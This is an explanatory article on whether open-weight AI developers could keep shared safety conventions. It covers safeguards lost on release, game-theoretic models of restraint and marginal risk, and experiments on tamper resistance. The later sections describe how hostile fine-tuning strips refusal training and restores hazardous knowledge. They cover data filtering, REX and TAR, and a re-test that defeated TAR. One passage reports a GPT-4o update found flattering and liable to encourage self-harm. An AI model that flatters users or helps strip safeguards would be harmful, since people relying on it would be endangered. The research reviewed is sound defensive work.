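# Shared safety conventions among open-weight AI developers

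## Open-weight models and what a shared safety convention would cover

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Software turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and uses the result to pick a likely next word. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, stored in files that can be copied like any others. Developers of open-weight models put these files on a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, while developers of closed models keep them on their own or a partner's servers and let users reach the model only through a service.

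No authority currently decides when a developer may do this. Any common safety rule would therefore have to be a convention, meaning a practice that several developers follow without an authority compelling them, expecting others to follow it too.

### What a download contains

Someone who has the weights can run the model without an account, examine how it works inside, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of new data so that it takes on a new task or manner. Which models they can run depends on their hardware. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models fit on a personal device while others need specialised machines. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in late 2026, needs specialised machines and has more parameters than any other open model.

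The press and many developers call open-weight models "open source". According to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the phrase mostly means open weights when applied to AI. Ordinary open-source software comes with its source code, from which others can rebuild the program, and a licence with few conditions. Rebuilding an AI model would take its training data and training code, and most developers publish neither. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Llama's licence restricts users, and the code released with the weights only runs the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data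 called for by the Open Source Initiative, one of several bodies with a formal definition of openness. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that published weights, data and training code, but such full releases are rare among the leading models. For safety, this means that outsiders can test almost any open-weight model but can seldom check what went into it.

### What a developer gives up on release

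Developers of closed models rarely rely on a single safeguard. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered approach, with protections in training, around the deployed product, and in monitoring afterwards, so that one layer may catch what another misses. Only the training protections are part of the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) examine what happens to the various controls once the weights are public.

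| Safeguard | While the model is closed | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Part of the weights | Travels with the file, but fine-tuning can remove it |
| Data filtering (leaving hazardous material out of the training data) | Part of the weights | Travels with the file; reversing it means teaching the model the missing material |
| Filters on users' requests and the model's answers | Run on the service's computers | The developer can publish filters too, and users can switch them off |
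| Account checks | The developer decides who gets access | Gone |
| Monitoring for misuse and closing accounts | The developer sees how people use the service | Gone |
| Marks that identify output as AI-made | The service can add them to every output | Users can run the model without them or strip them out |
| Correction and withdrawal | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies remain |

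Two OpenAI models illustrate the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which according to Casper and colleagues was downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. A hosting platform can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, but a determined person can still use a saved copy or find one elsewhere.

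A government can also ask a developer that controls access to its model to delay public release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited its closed model GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and opened it to the public on 9 July 2026. A developer of open weights could agree to the same kind of delay, but only before uploading the weights.

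Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Someone who runs a closed service can misjudge a model, learn from its use and correct the mistake. A developer that releases open weights loses most of its power to prevent harm on the day of release. After that, it relies on safeguards trained into the weights, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any of these. Developers can only hope to make undoing them burdensome. The usual name for the amount of effort an attacker needs to defeat a safeguard is tamper resistance.

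### Benefits and risks

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and open weights let people without that kind of money build on them. Bengio and colleagues give as examples the adaptation of models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. According to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), AI Singapore worked with Alibaba's Qwen model to make one for Southeast Asian languages. Open weights also let users keep sensitive data on their own machines and let more researchers look for flaws, which makes discovery likelier but doesn't guarantee it. The 2025 update adds that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques first developed on open ones. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk of release when a model is too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

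The risks come from the same freedom to copy and alter. A malicious user can remove a model's safeguards or train it for a harmful task, and then use it unmonitored. The best-documented harm is the production of synthetic child sexual abuse material. Bengio and colleagues reported in the 2025 update that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making it. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Open models can cause harm without malice too, because businesses that build on a flawed model inherit its flaws and may never install the corrected version. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note that these risks cross borders irreversibly and conclude that managing misuse is a shared international interest. Tse and colleagues, however, leave loss of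 human control over AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

### Who releases open weights

Ten developers matter most in late 2026, and nine of them have their headquarters in China or the United States.

| Developer | Country | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi |
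| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | China | GLM |
| Google | United States | Gemma |
| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse Glimmer |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron |
| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss |
| Thinking Machines | United States | A model launched in July 2026 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral |

The list is still growing. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026) describes two Western launches in a single week of October 2026. Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far, and the American start-up Reflection launched Beam, though it still had to finish safety testing before publishing the weights. Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models are nonetheless Chinese.

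Chinese models also lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone had 942 million. China's industry ministry puts downloads of the country's open models at more than 10 billion, but People's Daily, which reported the figure in November, did not say what the ministry counts. Neither figure measures how many copies are in use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model file as a download, including automated ones, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand machines adds only one download.

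Download counts are also an incomplete guide to whose participation a convention would need most. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The hazards that worry governments most, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, require more capable models, so the makers of the largest models (Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai among them) matter more than their download counts suggest. Alibaba's Qwen models were the starting point for 69 per cent of new derivatives, the models that others make by altering or merging released weights, in February 2026, so an agreement without Alibaba would miss most of what people build from open weights.

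### What developers could agree on

Open-weight developers have agreed on little so far. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release an advanced model openly. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still saw no consensus on how to manage the risks. A convention could cover testing and release decisions, common benchmarks, or disclosure, and developers could agree on any one of these without agreeing on the others.

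An agreement on testing and release would specify which tests a developer runs before uploading a model and which results stop the upload. Bengio and colleagues want open-weight developers to run the same tests as closed developers and more, since users can remove the protections. The obvious addition is a tampering evaluation, in which testers remove the safeguards and measure what the model can then do. Developers could also agree to release models in stages, for example by starting with vetted testers, then offering a monitored service, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming turns up.

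Agreeing on what counts as alarming is harder. One proposal is to judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. This avoids blaming a developer for dangers that already existed. But each developer can argue that its model adds little risk beyond the last release, and Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues propose that open-weight developers set lower warning levels than closed developers do, because they can't rely on later controls to limit the harm from a mistake.

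A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Without a common benchmark, two developers can both report that they tested for dangerous knowledge of biology even though they asked different questions and prepared their models differently, so nobody can compare their results. A shared benchmark would make comparison possible, but it would not commit anyone to holding back a model that scores badly.

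Disclosure is what a developer tells the public, usually in a model card, the document published with a model that describes its training, tests, limits and intended use. Casper and colleagues give an example of the problems that limited disclosure causes. Several research teams found that filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of hazardous biology, while another found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Outsiders have trouble working out why the results differ because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power the filtering took.

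Delay does more harm for some measures than for others. A developer can complete a model card a year after release, and anyone can run a new benchmark on public weights. But if someone discovers a dangerous ability only after release, the developer cannot withdraw it. For that reason, testing before release has the strongest case for priority, although it is also the most demanding measure for developers, who may have to delay or cancel a release.

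### Laws, licences and formats

Governments have begun to move toward laws, which bind even people who disagree with them. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe two measures from October 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology, and the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. By their account, neither measure sets a safety test that a model must pass before release. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights during the summer and decided against it.

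A licence between a developer and the people who download its model determines who may access, use and share the model. OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* describes a trade-off in which permissive terms encourage experiment but may offer less protection against misuse, while strict terms can limit collaboration. Even the strictest licence governs only users, and does not require the developer to test anything or rival developers to do anything.

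Technical formats look more like conventions, since developers adopt them voluntarily. People repackage models in the GGUF file format, for example, to run them on their own computers. Hugging Face also has a standard tag that uploaders use to record a derivative's parent model, and Lambert and Brand needed it to count derivatives, so a shared format can help with safety. But a file format spreads largely because users' software cannot open files in unusual formats. A developer who skips a tampering evaluation faces no such problem, since the model runs just as well and comes out sooner.

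## When rivals keep to a rule that nobody enforces

David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gives a philosophical account of how people keep to a rule without anyone enforcing it, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes this account as arguably still the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people do better by matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. Driving is the usual example. People in a country can all drive on the left or all drive on the right, but once everyone else drives on the right, a driver who keeps left will cause a crash.

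The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists five conditions in Lewis's definition of a convention. In a recurring situation, everyone follows the practice; everyone expects the others to follow it; everyone has roughly the same preferences; everyone wants the last person to follow it if all the rest do; and another practice would have served the same way if people had settled on it instead. Everyone must also know all this, know that the others know it, and so on. Such a practice sustains itself because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it.

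A file format such as GGUF fits this definition well, because each developer that adopts it makes it more useful to the rest. Suppose ten developers share a format and each benefits in proportion to the number of others using it. If one leaves, the remaining nine each lose a ninth of their benefit, but the one that left loses all of it, so nobody has to punish it for leaving.

If nine developers hold back a dangerous model and the tenth uploads one, anyone can download it, and the nine have given up a release for nothing. The tenth is harmed no more than the others and still gets its release. Safety tests have the same problem, because they protect people only if a bad result stops the upload. Shared benchmarks and model-card templates are more like formats, which become more useful as more developers adopt them, though a developer that expects to do badly may still prefer to avoid the comparison.

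### One holdout is enough

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Hirshleifer (1983) describes two kinds of shared goods. Everyone gets only as much of a weakest-link good as the smallest contributor provides. Restraint in releasing models is a good of this kind, because the least restrained developer sets the level of protection for everyone. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. A durable safeguard that one developer invents and publishes is roughly a best-shot good, since everyone can copy it.

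A small calculation shows what this does to incentives. Suppose that keeping a rule costs a developer c, in testing, delay and lost customers. Suppose also that a single unsafe release by anyone costs every developer H, through public backlash or stricter laws. Let q be the chance that all the other developers keep the rule. A developer that keeps it pays c for certain and suffers H if someone else breaks it, so its expected cost is c + (1 − q)H. A developer that breaks it saves c but brings about H itself, so its cost is H. Keeping the rule is the cheaper choice only when

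q > c/H.

If c is three tenths of H, a developer must think it more than 30 per cent likely that all the others will comply. This condition is harder to meet when there are more developers. With ten developers, if the other nine decide independently and are equally likely to comply, that likelihood must be about 87 per cent each, because 0.87 to the ninth power is roughly 0.3. With three developers, about 55 per cent is enough.

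| Number of developers | Reliability each needs if c/H is 0.3 | Reliability each needs if c/H is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 55% | 32% |
| 5 | 74% | 56% |
| 10 | 87% | 77% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |

Complying becomes worthwhile at these levels of reliability, but at least one developer is still likely to break the rule. If ten developers are each 87 per cent reliable, all ten will comply only about a quarter of the time.

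Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt, after an example from Rousseau. Hunters eat best if all of them go after a stag, but any of them can catch a hare alone, and the stag gets away if one person leaves. A hunter does best to stay if they trust the others and to leave if they doubt them, so both full cooperation and no cooperation are stable.

People usually contribute too little to shared goods because they can enjoy what others provide. Hirshleifer found that this shortfall shrinks under the weakest-link rule, because a person who contributes less also gets less. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in experiments where players moved one after another, and the results strongly supported the theory. The main obstacle would therefore be doubt about what others will do rather than temptation,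 and doubt is easier to treat. The problem is worse when people don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analysed that case and found several stable outcomes, and even the best was inefficient. Developers are probably in this position, since few of them know what a month's delay would cost a rival.

There is reason to think that temptation matters too. H covers only the harm that the developer suffers, while most of the damage from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on other people. A developer whose own loss is smaller than c will break the rule however reliable its rivals are.

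Harm can also build up with each unsafe release. Suppose there are ten developers, keeping the rule lowers a developer's payoff by 3, and each unsafe release lowers everyone's payoff by 1. A developer that breaks the rule avoids losing 3 but loses 1 from its own release, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. Trusting its rivals to keep the rule therefore doesn't give it a reason to do the same. But if all ten break the rule, each loses 10 instead of 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

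### The most optimistic developer decides

In the cases so far, the developers knew which releases were unsafe. In practice they have to estimate this, and *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that honest mistakes are enough to cause trouble. It describes several agents who can each take some action alone. All of them want only the common good, and each acts if it judges the action worthwhile. Some will judge too favourably and others too harshly. Even if the average judgement is about right, the agent with the most favourable judgement acts, and the others cannot stop it. Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse, by analogy with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

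In their model, each agent's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the true value is −1, meaning the action does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a single agent has a chance p of about 16 per cent of wrongly thinking the action good. The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about 50 per cent for four agents and 82 per cent for ten. The problem is worse when the action is irreversible, as publishing weights is.

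Agents can reduce the problem without talking to each other by raising their threshold for acting. A developer about to release an AI model should ask why equally capable rivals have held theirs back, and count their restraint as evidence against its own judgement. In one version of the mathematical model, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.54 when two agents could act, or 1 when four could.

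Developers who can communicate could pool what they know or take a majority vote. An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a case of voluntary restraint in science. After the publication of two studies that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for misuse and seek outside advice on risky ones, though no law required it. Requiring every developer to consent to a release would go too far the other way, because the most pessimistic developer would then decide.

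In the earlier version, Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much progress came from people who acted against the views of their peers, and that the advice to conform would seem to require Galileo to obey the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. They also worry that better coordination strengthens groups that are already powerful, such as criminal cartels. The same worry applies to open weights, because an agreement among a few large companies to hold models back could also protect them from competition.

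The unilateralist's curse is a problem only when a release is harmful on balance, and people disagree about whether it is. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models at the level of capability it discusses reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because researchers outside the companies can study them and the public learns what AI can do. If that is right, the optimist who releases such a model benefits everyone. The model of the curse also treats developers' errors as independent, but developers use similar tests and may all miss the same danger. Shared errors make the most optimistic developer less of an outlier, but they also make a vote among developers less likely to correct the mistake.

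### Judging a release by what is already available

A developer can accept all of this and still argue that its own release does no harm, because people can already get something just as dangerous. This is the marginal-risk test from the previous section. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the steps of the test for open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst first identifies a specific threat, how much risk it poses without open models, and what defences already exist. They then ask what risk open models add, how easily people could defend against it, and how uncertain the answers are.

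Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own trial analyses, from early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because fine-tuned models had made such images easy for non-experts to produce and defending against them looked hard.

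Kapoor and colleagues warned that the test alone cannot settle a release decision. It leaves out the benefits of release and any unforeseen risks, and it does not make developers coordinate. Developers have still used it in release decisions, as Thinking Machines did for its open model in 2026.

Each step in the argument for release can fail. The argument is that an equally dangerous model is already available, so anyone who wanted to misuse the new one could use the old one instead, and the new release therefore adds no harm.

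It is hard for a company to establish that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief on company practice, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that a company may overrate a rival's model or underrate its safeguards, and that competitive pressure makes both mistakes more likely. The comparison is easier when the rival's weights are open, because the company can download and test them, but it should then run a tampering evaluation on both models.

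According to Williams and colleagues, people would use the old model instead only if they know it can help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. A famous model that is easy to run could reach people who would never have found an obscure one. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone.

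Some harms also grow with the number of users, regardless of what other models are available. If a model gives dangerous health advice, a second model with the same fault will give it to more people.

A developer's marginal risk can also be small when the total risk is very high. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines developers who each have an 80 per cent chance of building a system that could kill everyone. The first system built has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, and if it is safe it prevents later disasters. With two developers the chance of catastrophe is 86.4 per cent. A third raises it to 89.3 per cent, and could truthfully say that it had added less than three percentage points.

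The most serious problem comes from applying the test repeatedly. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model with a world without modern AI and comparing it with the most dangerous models already available, and finds developers inconsistent about which they mean. If they mean the available models, every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that increases total risk by no more than 5 per cent over what is already available. After twenty releases that each use the full allowance, total risk has grown by about 165 per cent and every developer has obeyed the rule. Ten developers releasing two models a year each would reach that level in one year. If they had measured against the risk at the start of the year, the second release would have failed the test.

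The moving comparison also makes the limit easier to evade. A developer whose model would add 10 per cent can publish an intermediate version first, so that neither release breaks the limit. Williams and colleagues add that when developers compare themselves with competitors, the least responsible company in effect sets the standard for all of them. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing open releases with earlier ones and calls the practice a "slippery slope".

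Total risk doesn't have to grow this way, though. Bengio and colleagues noted in their 2025 report that better defences in society can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable. A fixed baseline could then be too strict, since it would count dangers that people have learned to handle.

The argument for release is strongest when a true equivalent is already on the hosting platforms. In that case, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of its model and protects almost nobody. Tse and colleagues agree that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities. The worked example gives the same result, since q falls to zero once someone has broken the rule.

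The argument that one more release makes no difference holds only after someone else has released an equivalent model. If developers adopt it in advance, they are all free to follow whoever goes first, and only the developer that reaches a new capability first has any reason to hold back. If that developer expects its rivals to catch up soon, it has little reason either. Williams and colleagues describe a legal parallel in which a worker becomes ill after exposure in five asbestos mines, any two of which would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can say that its own carelessness made no difference, yet in some jurisdictions all five are liable. A workable convention could exempt models that are truly equivalent to those already released and measure every improvement against a baseline set at a fixed date. It would also need a way to revise that baseline as defences improve.

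### What could hold restraint in place

Repeated dealings can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford entry describes an argument by the economist Robert Sugden that people who meet repeatedly may settle on tit-for-tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does. His example is two academics who swap houses every summer and must each decide whether to leave the other's house clean.

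The ten developers in the earlier example each pay 3 to keep the rule and suffer 1 from each unsafe release. If they face the same choice with every new generation of models, and one violation permanently ends everyone's compliance, a violator gains 2 once and then loses 7 in every later round. It loses 7 because it suffers 10 where it would have paid 3. A developer therefore does better by keeping the rule if the chance of another round after each one is above two in nine, or about 22 per cent.

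That threshold is low, but the punishment is that nine more developers release unsafe models, which hurts the public and the punishers themselves. Forgiveness also helps less than usual, because a developer that returns to the rule cannot recall the model it already released. Milder sanctions are more believable. Lewis expected people to reproach or distrust those who break a convention, and developers could go a little further by shutting a violator out of shared test results.

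Sanctions require that others notice a violation. Loke and Casper (2026), in The Wire China, argue that open weights help here because researchers in any country can inspect a published model without having to trust its developer. They think this makes open models a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China, which also share an interest in avoiding an accident that turns the public against open AI. But outsiders can inspect a model only after its release, when a violation has already done its damage, and the weights don't reveal which tests the developer ran. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes DeepSeek and Alibaba for following OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks with models of similar capability but no comparable evaluations. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to take their word for it. Letting an independent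 tester examine a model before release would partly solve this problem.

Buyers and hosting platforms could make it more expensive to break the rule by turning away developers that skip the tests. Kapoor and colleagues advise companies that build on open models to bargain for responsible practices, and Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms as one of the main points of control after release. If the threat of losing customers or hosting cut the net cost of compliance from 0.3 of H to 0.1, the reliability that each of ten developers must expect of the others would fall from 87 to 77 per cent. If the losses exceeded the cost of testing, a developer would do better by complying, whatever its rivals did. However, buyers are more likely to insist on reliable models than on tests for help with biological weapons, since the harm from such weapons would mostly fall on others. A developer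 that one platform turns away can also use another or let users share the files directly.

The calculation's simplifications also make restraint look harder than it is. Developers watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. In the extreme case where the other nine all do the same thing, a 30 per cent chance that they comply is enough. The ten developers also don't matter equally, because only one close to the frontier can release a new dangerous capability. An agreement among the three or four leaders might prevent most such releases for a while.

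Partial restraint can also help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) examines "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. It finds that self-enforcing arrangements can leave participants better off. If most developers hold back, fewer dangerous models circulate and the first one may arrive later.

Other simplifications make restraint look easier, such as assuming that the number of developers stays fixed. A capability that only three developers have today may be within reach of ten next year. In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues put the leading open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Leading developers that agree to hold back a capability therefore mostly gain time, and the value of the agreement depends on whether defenders use that time to repair software or strengthen other protections before a newcomer releases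 the weights of a model with that capability.

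## Experiments on whether safeguards survive changes to the weights

An agreement among developers to put safeguards into every open-weight model would protect people only as long as the safeguards withstood changes to the weights. To test this, researchers build a safeguard into a model, fine-tune the model to break it, and check how much of the dangerous ability comes back. They usually give the length of a fine-tuning attack in steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights shift slightly, so a longer attack takes more computing and more text, which researchers count in tokens (words or pieces of words).

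Most of these experiments use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but test expert knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25 per cent.

### Why refusal training comes off easily

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous quantity of text. Developers then use a much smaller set of examples to train it to refuse harmful requests. This second stage changes when the model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that calls the product of fine-tuning a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. An attacker can strip the wrapper quickly because the attack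 only has to restore a behaviour. According to the paper, safeguards added after pretraining had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

People can also remove refusals without meaning to. When a company fine-tunes an open model on its own documents, the training rewards the model for doing the company's task well but not for continuing to refuse. Both behaviors depend on the same weights, so the refusals can weaken as the model gets better at the task. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, point out that the company may then publish the altered model or offer it as a service, where malicious users can find it. A safeguard that survived only well-intentioned fine-tuning would therefore still prevent some harm.

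A model's resistance to manipulation through prompts does not show how well its safeguards will hold up against someone who has the weights. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially harder to manipulate through prompts than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. It added that users who run such a model on their own machines can still get around its safeguards.

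### Leaving the knowledge out

An attacker can't restore knowledge that a model never learned. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, removing text about hazardous biology from the training data for some of them.

The filter works in two stages. A program first searches each document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, then read the rest and picked out the hazardous ones. Running the classifier took 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model. The strictest version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document the word list catches, which came to 8.42 per cent of documents in the main training stage.

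The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Filtering caused no observed drop in scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material.

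Filtering failed to protect models when the hazardous information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across the attacks. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence in the study.

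This weakness matters more for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model may add little to what a person could find with the same search tool. Casper and colleagues suggest that a lack of knowledge might still limit a model that can search, because human experts search their own field better than novices do. They knew of no test of this in large models.

The 10,000-step result may not hold for the largest open models. The models in the experiment were small and were trained on too little text to compete with others of their size. The researchers measured knowledge only through quiz questions, and they ran the attacks on their own defence. They acknowledge that a better attack would probably extract more knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody knows whether larger models need more thorough filtering. They might, because larger models can learn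 a fact from fewer examples and so could learn more from the few documents that slip past the filter.

Filtering training data seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, where precise facts come from a small share of documents, but it doesn't reliably work for tendencies such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Two groups of researchers found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has failed for some narrower scientific topics. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

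O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology in addition to filtering. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

### Putting hazardous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering depends on finding hazardous documents before training, and it always misses some. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates such mistakes better. During training, text labelled as hazardous can change only a designated set of weights, which the developer later removes. The researchers found that very little information from hazardous text they had failed to label leaked into the remaining weights. In tests on an artificial bilingual dataset and on biology articles from Wikipedia, the method removed the target knowledge with less damage to other knowledge than filtering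 caused. It also withstood hostile fine-tuning, but it makes training less efficient.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) applies the same idea to a model that has already been pretrained. Its method, REX, is designed for mixture-of-experts models, a common type among large open-weight releases. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. REX adds new experts and lets hazardous text update only those. The model trains on general text without using the new experts, so the original ones keep their general abilities. Hazardous knowledge already stored in the original experts is no longer reinforced and fades. The developer then deletes the new experts and publishes the rest of the model.

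*Safin-1.5* (2026) uses REX in a model that its developers update repeatedly. Each update can bring back suppressed knowledge, even when the new data is unrelated to the hazard. Open-weight models have a similar problem after release, because people fine-tune them and then fine-tune the results.

REX is attractive as a shared convention because a developer could apply it late, without repeating pretraining. The developer could also publish the reduced model and keep the complete one for vetted researchers. But the method works only if old knowledge really fades from the original experts, and outsiders have disproved claims of this kind before.

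### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known of those claims concerns TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, gave Meta's Llama-3-8B an ordinary safeguard and then put the model through 750 rounds of simulated attack. In each round, the training program worked out what short fine-tuning attacks would do to the model, and adjusted the original weights so that the attacked version would still fail at hazardous questions. The procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

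λ₁ × (average hazard after a simulated attack on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of general ability in θ),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts. The second term is necessary because a developer could make a model perfectly tamper-resistant by filling it with random numbers.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the scores after attack are averages over all the attacks.

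| Field | Hazardous questions: no defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | General knowledge: no defence | General knowledge: TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Under the same attacks, models with older defences recovered to more than 60 per cent in biology, so TAR looked like a large advance. However, it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, and few developers would accept that loss if their rivals did not use TAR. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 64 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

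Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then re-tested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise. They ran three of the original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, using the original code and the published model, and repeated each attack five times with different random choices. Two of the three attacks had originally failed completely, and the other had reached about 45 per cent. In the re-test, the best run of each attack passed 60 per cent, close to the undefended model. The original figures fell within the range of the re-test results, so they weren't wrong, but an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

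An earlier version of the TAR model scored at chance when researchers used the standard question format, but above 45 per cent when they presented the same questions differently, without changing the weights. A later version fixed this but was less likely to answer harmless biology questions.

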